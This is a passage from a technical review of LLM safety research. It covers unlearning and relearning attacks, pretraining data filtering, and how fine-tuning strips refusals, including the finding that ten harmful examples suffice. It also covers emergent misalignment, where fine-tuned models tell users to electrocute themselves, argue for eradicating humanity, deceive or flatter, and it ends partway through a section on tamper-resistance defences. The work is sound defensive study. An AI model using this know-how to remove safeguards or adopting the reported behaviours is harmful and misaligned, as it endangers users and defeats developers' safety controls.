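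Retraining is a better test of whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model. Researchers divide a set of facts into two groups that share as little information as possible and apply unlearning to both. They then retrain the model on one group and ask it about the other. The retraining data doesn't contain the answers to those questions, so if the model can answer them again, the answers must still have been in its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Llama 3.1 8B. RMU lowered the model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining raised it to 54.6%. In biology, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 26.7%, then rose to 49.8%. The paper also cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger with recovery rates above 88%.

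Even unrelated training can undo unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a relative of RMU, quickly stopped working when they continued training the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which could hardly have taught it the missing answers. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which quantisation also revealed supposedly forgotten information. A plausible reason is that many unlearning updates are smaller than the gap between the values quantisation allows, so rounding erases them. RA², however, kept its low WMDP scores after rounding to 8 and 4 bits.

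These results show that the usual methods mostly hide knowledge. Hiding it can still be useful in a closed model, where users can't change the weights and the provider can repeat the test after each update.

### Methods designed to last

Two groups give nearly the same explanation for why unlearned knowledge comes back. A model's activations on hazardous text vary most along a few directions, which mostly carry information the model also needs for harmless text. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) report in *RepSelect* that in Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 strongest directions for hazardous biology text also accounted for 36% of the variation on related harmless text. These directions corresponded to very common words and broad terms such as "virus", while weaker ones responded to specialised details. Unlearning methods mostly change the strong directions, which harms general ability, and later training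 restores those directions first.

Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that retraining reverses along a direction with variance σ² after T steps:

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, 99% of the change along it has gone by the time the weaker direction has recovered 5%. The formula treats training as linear, but in their measurements the dominant directions often recovered by more than 90%, and the weaker ones by much less.

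RepSelect calculates the weight update that would reduce the unwanted knowledge, then shrinks the update's 512 strongest components. A component ten times as strong as the weakest of these keeps a tenth of its size. ROME uses C⁻¹ for a similar purpose. Before calculating the update, RepSelect briefly trains a temporary adapter to bring out the unwanted behaviour, which matters for tendencies the model normally suppresses. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

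Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods, including NPO and RMU, on three models and five kinds of unwanted content. After retraining, RepSelect's remaining reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best alternative, and MMLU scores stayed within 1 to 2% of the original. The ratios are so large partly because every method had to stop at a strict limit on side effects, and within that limit NPO and RMU had removed hardly any biology knowledge even before retraining.

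RepSelect worked better on knowledge than on behaviour. For biology facts in Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the correct answer's tokens rose only from 1.7% to 3.3% after retraining. For answers that encouraged cruelty to animals, it rose from 12.8% to 17.8%, about 13% below the original model's level. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per token makes a particular 50-token answer a thousand times less likely. But this is not very reassuring, because a model can encourage cruelty in countless wordings. The return of a behaviour is also weaker evidence than the return of facts that the training only hid it, since new examples can teach a behaviour afresh but can't teach facts they don't contain.

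Minor component unlearning (MCU), the method of Xiao and colleagues, removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with MLP breaking, which makes the outputs of feed-forward blocks perpendicular to the original ones, and with CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that filters the dominant directions out of the gradients. The table shows the biology results for Llama 3.1 8B:

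| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| MLP breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

With the full combination, accuracy stayed close to chance after retraining, and MMLU fell by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU alone added little. MCU helped more on cybersecurity, where accuracy after retraining was 31.6% with the full combination and 37.2% without MCU. RMU lowered MMLU by almost 20 points here, far more than on Zephyr, so the damage it does depends heavily on the model and settings.

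These are the best results so far for removing knowledge from a finished model. But an average MMLU score can hide losses in virology or computer security, as it did for CUT, and a more determined attacker could train for longer.

### Is factual editing a fair comparison?

Methods such as ROME and MEMIT, which change what a model says about a fact, are a reasonable baseline for unlearning a short list of known facts. They are poorly suited to removing a whole field of knowledge, because someone would have to write down every dangerous fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and the edited model could still reach some of them by another route. For instance, a ROME edit changes the object the model gives for a subject, but not the subject it gives for an object.

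Success is also measured differently for editing. An edit can pass CounterFact's test while the old answer remains quite likely. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested how much of the old knowledge remains. A fair comparison would therefore put edited models through the same retraining tests. If the goal is to remove particular training data, the comparison would also include a model retrained without that data.

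### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main corpus. In another version, they ran a small classifier on some of the flagged documents and restored the ones it labeled harmless. The version with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

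The filtered models showed no loss in unrelated abilities. When they had to judge each answer separately instead of choosing from a list, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. They also withstood further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times more than the best methods applied after pretraining could resist. Training on encyclopaedia articles did not restore any of the dangerous knowledge, as expected if the models had never learned it.

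O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding synthetic documents with deliberately false information about biological threats, which might have made relearning harder. This didn't clearly help and often raised scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the model still learned the vocabulary from the false documents.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. Adding circuit breaking made such information harder to use, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text. Filtering also can't help with a model that has already been trained. And it is better suited to removing facts than to shaping conduct, since Sam and colleagues found that a model pretrained only on harmless text was the least safe of those they compared.

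A more cautious filter removes less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the margin above chance, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Stricter settings mainly risked removing ordinary chemistry and biology knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

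### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering also takes dangerous knowledge away from people with a good reason to use it, such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to train one model that a provider can offer with or without that knowledge. The method, called GRAM, adds a module for each sensitive subject, consisting of a small group of neurons in every feed-forward block. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions, but the software updates the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes entirely. Most virology-specific knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes it.

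They tested GRAM on models of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the deletion still held up well when the model was trained further on that subject. An unlearning method applied after pretraining lost almost all its effect in the same test. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one, and its four modules can be kept or deleted in sixteen combinations. When half the training data had no subject labels, GRAM isolated the sensitive knowledge better than filtering, because unlabelled virology text still tended to train the virology module.

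A low-rank adapter can serve much the same purpose as GRAM. The developer pretrains a model on filtered data, trains an adapter on the sensitive subject and gives the adapter only to approved users. This method matched GRAM in the main experiments, but using several adapters at once made the model worse.

Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters. The gap in virology knowledge between models with and without the virology module widened with size, but larger models still had more of this knowledge after the deletion than smaller ones. Nobody has yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. A developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules, but a leaked module would immediately restore the knowledge. The developer also has to choose the sensitive subjects before pretraining, so it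 will have no module to delete if another subject later turns out to be dangerous.

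## How later fine-tuning weakens safety

Most safeguards are refusals that a model learned late in training, and anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards can weaken them without meaning to. The hospital could do this even if it trained the model only on good discharge letters. The risk is greater if a few harmful answers have slipped into its data. If the data consistently contains bad advice on one subject, the model may start to behave badly on subjects the data doesn't cover.

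### Ordinary data with no harmful content

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on Dolly. For Llama 2, it rose from less than 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly.

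A year later, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, trained low-rank adapters on Dolly for six small chat models. They used 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abuse, and a classifier counted the toxic replies:

| Model | Pretrained | Developer's chat version | Chat version tuned on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
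| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning on Dolly, a dataset that isn't meant to contain toxic text, undid most of the developers' improvement in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Llama 2 was the only exception. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists elasticity as a possible explanation. This is the idea that pretraining used so much more data than safety training that a model easily slips back towards its pretrained behaviour. But elasticity can't explain why Gemma 2B ended up more toxic than its pretrained version.

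Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, producing 138 versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. The effect depended heavily on the training data. Adapters trained on 1,600 Alpaca examples weakened refusal in all 21 runs, by a median of 22 points, and Dolly and a set of coding instructions did so in most runs. Arithmetic problems weakened refusal in only one model, and medical exam questions in none.

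The result for medical questions is mildly reassuring for the hospital, but its letters are free text written on request, so training on them may have an effect closer to Alpaca's. The hospital also can't rely on someone else's test of the same recipe, because when Cao and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, harmful compliance typically changed by about 5 points and once by 26.

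Full fine-tuning weakens safety more than training an adapter does. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate was 75% with full fine-tuning and 2% with an adapter. The adapter's advantage shrank with more data, and its rate of unsafe answers reached 45% after 5,000 examples. Training the model on 256 more refusals beforehand didn't help, as its rate still rose from 0% to 86%. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, although the MMLU score of the model without the extra refusals fell from 69% to 55%.

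### A few harmful examples

Explicitly harmful data weakens safety much faster. Qi and colleagues found that ten examples of a model complying with harmful requests raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scoring answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 50%. The models also complied with kinds of request that weren't in the examples. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (Stanford HAI, 2024), by the same group, concludes that such training removes the safeguards that held harmful behaviour back more than it teaches new harmful behaviour.

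Those ten examples were the whole training set, so ten among thousands of discharge letters would probably have less effect. But in the trading game that Baines and colleagues used, changing 2% of the examples was enough to make a model stop following its charter. Screening the data helps but can't guarantee safety. Stanford HAI reports that examples moderation tools did not flag could have much the same effect.

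### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that refuses after beginning with "I can't" will help if it begins with "Here are" instead, much as the pretrained model would. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way.

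If so, a small change can have a large effect. Suppose a model chooses between an opening that refuses and one that helps, and the refusal scores 3 points higher. The model then refuses with probability σ(3), or 95%. Training on ordinary instructions, whose answers almost never open with a refusal, might lower the difference by 4 points. The probability of refusing would then fall to σ(−1), or 27%, even if nothing else in the model had changed.

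The 2024 paper found that making a model without safety training more likely to open with a refusal was enough to make it about as safe as a model with that training. Guo and colleagues tried a similar approach on models that had lost their refusals, starting every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" without changing the weights. Unsafe answers fell from 60% to 2% in one Llama model, but only from 86% to 35% in another, so the opening words don't fully explain a model's safety.

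To look for the change inside the models, Cao and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probes worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, where the model generates its first word, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened and 87% in the others. The separation tended to be smaller in versions where compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

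This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model forget which requests are harmful. It doesn't prove that the fading signal causes the compliance, because a probe shows what information the activations contain, not how the model uses it. A probe for the length of the request, which is irrelevant here, also got worse at that last token, though its decline followed refusal much less closely.

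Guo and colleagues copied a safe model's last-layer activations into its fine-tuned version just before the answer, which restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This is weak causal evidence, because the last layer's output determines the next token almost by itself, so the result was nearly guaranteed.

### Gradients that work against safety

Another explanation looks at the direction of each training step. Let S be a score for how strongly a model prefers to refuse a harmful request, and let L be the loss on an ordinary training example. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the score by approximately

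ΔS ≈ −η ∇L · ∇S

If the two gradients point partly in the same direction, lowering the loss also lowers the safety score. Even a harmless example can therefore weaken safety if learning it changes some of the weights that safety depends on. Hu, Huang and colleagues use the dot product of the two gradients in *GradShield* to estimate how much each training example will erode safety.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measured a related overlap between the whole fine-tuning update and the directions to which a model's safety is most sensitive. In two small models, updates from datasets that looked harmless but badly damaged safety overlapped with these directions about as much as updates from openly harmful data did. Updates from ordinary datasets overlapped much less.

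Overlap affects how bad the damage is, but Guo and colleagues showed that damage can occur even with little overlap. They used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Training on these examples still led to unsafe answers for 53% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. In one of the six comparisons, the low-conflict examples did more damage than the random ones. The formula describes a single small step, and after many steps the first gradients may no longer predict the effect of training well.

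They propose instead that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions in the last layers. After fine-tuning, their measure of this sensitivity had risen 11-fold in the last feed-forward block for refusals, but only 1.2-fold for science questions. However, they calculated it from gradients of the log-probability of refusing, which grow automatically when refusals become unlikely. The increase could therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause, although that wouldn't explain why the middle layers became less sensitive.

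### Learning to comply

Ordinary instruction data also trains models to comply, because almost every example pairs a request with a direct answer rather than a refusal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it more likely to answer harmful ones. Xue and colleagues saw a mild form of this when their fix for over-refusal let a few more attacks succeed. So if the hospital trains its model to answer emergency physicians' questions about overdoses, it should then retest the model on harmful requests.

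This explanation fits the difference between Alpaca and the medical exam questions, because Alpaca trains a model to carry out many kinds of requests, while the exam questions train it on one narrow task. It is also compatible with the other two explanations, since learning to comply may be the reason helpful openings become more likely, and the gradients are the mechanism that produces this change.

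### Narrow bad data and broad misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful answers to people who ask for them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers even to ordinary questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity.

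In the experiment's control, the user asked for nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The difference must therefore have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

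Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also produced it with human-written chemistry answers from a public forum. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect, but even the most upvoted ones caused some misalignment, so part of the effect may be the loss of safety that any fine-tuning can cause. In most cases, misalignment grew as the model fitted its narrow data better. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't make the model much less misaligned for the same fit to that data.

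### A persona that exists before the training

Fine-tuning a model on code can also change its answers on unrelated subjects. One theory is that a pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of author, and that training on bad answers strengthens its representation of a reckless or malicious one, which then affects its answers on every subject. A rival theory is that the weight changes that serve the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too.

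Nadaf tested these theories on Qwen2.5-14B. He had the original model process the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Since only the description changed, differences in the residual stream reflected how the model represented the speaker. In each of four subjects, including code, he kept the four directions that accounted for most of the difference. The resulting subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would, so the model evidently had something like a reckless persona, shared across subjects, before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice.

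He then interfered with these directions in several ways:

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with random directions removed |
| Removed from the weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Added to the activations of the original model | up to 45.4% | none with a random direction |

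The contrast between the first two rows is surprising. A plausible reason is that blocking the gradient stops the matrices from learning to write along the persona directions, but the original weights already write along them. Training can still strengthen the persona by changing the inputs to those weights. The two experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison isn't exact.

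The intervention that brought broad misalignment to 0% also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, reducing its rate of giving such advice from 90% to zero. It may therefore have prevented broad misalignment only by preventing the model from learning to give bad advice at all. Removing the directions from the model's activations after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may come from other parts of the model, or removal after training may be a weaker intervention. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

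Nadaf's own runs on the original code data failed to reproduce the control result. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers with the insecure version than with the educational one, but this difference didn't show up in its later behaviour.

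Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found more evidence of a shared mechanism. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they picked the five attention heads that contributed most to misalignment, and three of the five were the same in all the copies. Replacing the five heads' outputs with those of the original model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine questions, though, and both this study and Nadaf's used Qwen2.5 models.

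### How quickly does a misaligned model recover?

Some early studies reported that a little good data reverses emergent misalignment, suggesting the change is superficial. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first seemed to confirm this. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first stage misaligned the model. About 40 safe examples realigned it, and further risky advice no longer seemed to misalign it.

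But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared and the model became misaligned again. They conclude that length also explains most of the apparent speed of recovery, although their results provide more evidence about the immunity than about the speed. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to an abrupt change in the adapter's weights. The researchers looked for this change too, but found no consistent link.

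Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment repeatedly and say their results don't mean it is absent, although the title suggests it may be an illusion. Their experiments undermine claims about how easily it appears and disappears, at least for one base model.

### Misaligned or just less capable?

A model damaged by fine-tuning can give bad advice because it has lost the ability to give good advice. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to distinguish this loss of ability from a real change in behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out items on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice was not tested on medical questions. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the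 same prompts with good answers.

For each behaviour, the shift is the increase in its rate divided by the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, gives a shift of 0.5. These are the averages over all the datasets, with separate scores for general ability and for the share of coherent answers:

| Model | Average shift | Ability (points) | Coherent answers (points) |
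|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The controls hardly shifted, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning in general explains the result. Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's high score, but four other models shifted by about 0.2 or more while their ability barely changed. The fall in coherence is harder to dismiss because EMERGE excludes incoherent answers, so for some models the shift is measured on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of replies.

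Training on consistently bad answers therefore does cause emergent misalignment, but the effect is much less uniform than the first reports suggested. The two newest models were the least affected, though for Qwen3.8 this may be because the adapters left much of its unusual architecture unchanged. On the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, the models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of zero, even though they had become more discriminatory on EMERGE. Models with the same score on those questions often differed widely in how much they deceived or flattered users. Each model was trained only once per dataset, so small differences between models mean little.

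The persona theory also has support from outside the Qwen2.5 family. Rao and colleagues cite 2025 work in which OpenAI researchers found internal features for misaligned personas that controlled the effect across different models and training setups. But Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still contested, because the evidence for each theory comes from a different mix of data, models and training methods. The hospital could miss this kind of damage entirely if it tested only refusals. Rao and colleagues tried a standard set of harmful requests on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal, because the bad answers came in response to harmless questions.

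## Keeping safeguards in place through later fine-tuning

The hospital wants its model's safeguards to survive training on discharge letters, while someone who downloads the same model to write malware wants to remove them. How much a defence can do depends largely on when it acts. A developer can strengthen a model before anyone else customises it. During and after customisation, only whoever runs the training can protect the model, so defences at those stages prevent accidental loss of safeguards but can't stop someone from deliberately removing them on their own computer.

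### Before customisation: rehearsing the attack

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse with the weights it has. A tamper-resistant model should also refuse after someone has changed those weights. Booster, a method from 2024, therefore simulates a small harmful update during safety training. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write the gradient it uses as

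g = g_safe + λ(g_harm − g′_harm)

Here g_safe is the gradient on examples of refusal, g_harm is the gradient on harmful answers, and g′_harm is g_harm recalculated after one simulated harmful step. The difference in brackets is large where a small harmful step makes fast progress, so the extra term pushes the weights towards values where such a step makes little progress. Vaccine, a related method, disturbs the model's activations instead of its weights and trains the model to refuse anyway. Akram and colleagues combined the two methods, which took about four times the computation per training step. They tested the combination on ten prompts with a single run per setting, so their best refusal rate after an attack, 50%, represents five refusals.

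One simulated step is a poor rehearsal for an attacker who takes thousands. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces Patcher, which simulates a much longer attack:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the model's weights from the copy's. The difference, δ, is the attack vector.
3. Train the model on safe answers for 1,000 steps, using the loss below.
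4. Start again with a new copy, for 15 rounds in all.

loss = αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ)

L is the usual loss on safe answers, θ is the model's weights, and α is 0.5. The first term trains the model to refuse even after the attack has shifted its weights, and the second trains it to refuse with its current weights. An earlier method, TAR, also simulates multi-step attacks, but it soon takes too much compute because it calculates a new attack for every defensive step, whereas Patcher uses each attack vector a thousand times.

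The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. After the defence, the experimenters fine-tuned all its weights for 2,000 steps, by default on 200 harmful examples and 800 arithmetic problems. The table shows how many harmful requests from AdvBench the model then answered:

| Source of the harmful examples | Plain safety training | Vaccine | Booster | TAR | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (Patcher trained on other examples from it) | 56.0% | 72.6% | 57.4% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
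| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 78.5% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 84.5% | 77.7% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

Patcher did far better than the other methods on data similar to what it had rehearsed on, but on Toxic-DPO it beat plain safety training by less than 5 points. An attacker chooses the data, so the bottom row is the most relevant. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. The older methods mostly did no better than plain safety training, and Vaccine and TAR did worse, though this may be partly because a rival chose the settings.

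Patcher's protection does seem to come from simulating a longer attack. It gave little protection with 50 simulated steps and improved quickly up to 300. The model still learned arithmetic about as well as one with plain safety training. Training took 2.25 times as long, or 1.55 times with the attack and the defence running in parallel on separate processors, but a developer only has to do it once.

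### During customisation: mixing in refusals and filtering the data

The simplest safeguard during fine-tuning is to add some refusals to the customer's data. How well this works depends on what else the data contains. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. When the harmful examples were mildly toxic conversations, the fine-tuned model answered 16% of harmful requests, and adding refusals reduced this to zero. When they were explicit answers to dangerous questions, it answered 98%, and adding refusals reduced this only to 93%.

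Their own method, GradShield, removes examples instead. It scores each one by how far its gradient works against the model's preference for refusing. The score needs only one harmful prompt, and it measures that preference as the difference between the model's scores for "I" and "Sure" as the first word of the answer. A provider would use it as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the customer's data and run a safety test. If the model passes, deliver it.
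2. If it fails, score every example.
3. Fit one or two bell curves to the scores, guess a threshold that separates the harmful examples from the rest, and drop everything above it.
4. Fine-tune the original model again on what remains, then test both safety and the customer's task.
5. If the model is still unsafe, lower the threshold. If it has become bad at the task, raise it. After a set number of attempts, reject the job.

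In the test with explicit answers, GradShield reduced compliance from 98% to 1%, and Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, reduced it to 7%. With GradShield, the model summarised dialogues just as well as without filtering. Llama Guard did much worse on 100 examples that taught the model to present itself as completely obedient but contained nothing openly harmful. Compliance in that test was 75% without a defence, 53% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield.

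If the data passes the first test, the customer pays nothing extra. If it fails, scoring takes about as long as one pass through the data, which adds 25% to a four-pass job. The second round of fine-tuning roughly doubles the bill.

These results seem to contradict those of Guo and colleagues, who found that choosing the instructions that conflicted least with safety hardly helped. The difference probably comes from the datasets. Hu and colleagues mixed a minority of clearly harmful examples into summaries that did little damage on their own, whereas Guo and colleagues chose among general instructions that all taught the model to comply. GradShield is better at finding bad examples than at making a risky kind of data safe. When 90% of the examples were harmful, the model still answered 25% of harmful requests after two rounds of filtering. The method also assumes that the safety test is reliable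 and that nobody has hidden harmful training behind a secret trigger or a cipher.

### Protecting the first words, and the rest of the refusal

If fine-tuning mostly damages the opening of a refusal, a provider could limit how much the first few words of an answer may change. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, tested how far this goes. Their method, SafeHold, adds two terms to the customer's usual loss:

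loss = customer's loss + 0.6 × anchor + 1.0 × refusal

The anchor is the KL divergence between the current model's probabilities for the first word of its answer and the original model's, averaged over eight fixed harmful prompts. The refusal term is the ordinary training loss on a complete written refusal to the same prompts. They fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples each and then asked for malicious code:

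| Added to the training | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.1% |
| Anchor on the first word | 71.9% |
| Anchor, plus the first word of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Complete refusal without the anchor | 43.3% |
| Anchor and complete refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

Protecting only the first word left most of the damage in place, because the models had learned to apologise and then help. In a separate experiment, one fine-tuned model had at least a 90% chance of opening with a refusal on 32 requests, but it went on to write harmful content for 22 of them.

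The original models answered 52% of these requests, so SafeHold left them more cautious about malicious code than before. The protected models also wrote correct programs slightly more often than the originals. But the training data was entirely harmful, so these results don't show how well a model would learn a customer's legitimate task under the same protection. Each training step also processes eight safety prompts alongside a single customer example. Oddly, the undefended models reportedly refused 59% of the harmless XSTest prompts while complying with 95% of harmful ones, so SafeHold's low over-refusal rate of 2.7% needs independent confirmation.

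### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes want to train a model on data with a known flaw, such as working code full of security holes. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to produce that flaw to the training examples. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a version that puts one of three such instructions, chosen at random for each example, before the user's first message. Training is otherwise unchanged, and the instruction is absent when people use the model.

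This sounds perverse, but it changes what the model has to learn. A model that writes insecure code because someone asked for it needs no change of character to fit the data. The same reasoning applies to the security-course control in the original work on emergent misalignment. One of two October 2025 papers called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) sketches a rough mathematical model. Roughly, training only has to close the gap between what the data shows and what the instruction already produces, and only a share k of that change carries over to prompts without the instruction:

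change ≈ k × (rate in the data − rate the instruction already produces)

Suppose all the code in the training data is insecure, and the model initially writes insecure code 5% of the time by default and 80% of the time when told to. Fitting the data fully without the instruction would raise the default rate by 95 points. Fitting it with the instruction would raise the instructed rate by only 20 points. If k is 0.5, half of that increase carries over to the default rate, which rises by 10 points to 15%.

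The other paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that inoculated models very rarely showed the unwanted trait by default, though they had still learned it. After training on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, a model behaved well with no system prompt but became broadly misaligned when told "You are evil". Telling it that it writes insecure code, or even secure code, had some of the same effect. A software company might well use the secure-code prompt, so anyone who relies on this method should test the model with the prompts it will be used with. The method also requires knowing in advance what is wrong with the data.

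### After customisation: adding a safety vector

A provider can change the weights again after fine-tuning. SafeLoRA does this by projecting an adapter's changes onto directions derived from the difference between a developer's chat model and its pretrained version, which removes changes that don't fit those directions. It failed in Hu and colleagues' test with explicit harmful answers, where the model complied with 99% of harmful requests.

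Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, add something to the weights instead. EnchTable needs a safe model with the same architecture as the customised one, such as the developer's chat version. It works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the safe model on harmful answers, treating the model as a linear function of its weights. This makes the change cleaner and easier to reuse.
2. Subtract the harmful copy's weights from the safe model's. The result is a safety vector.
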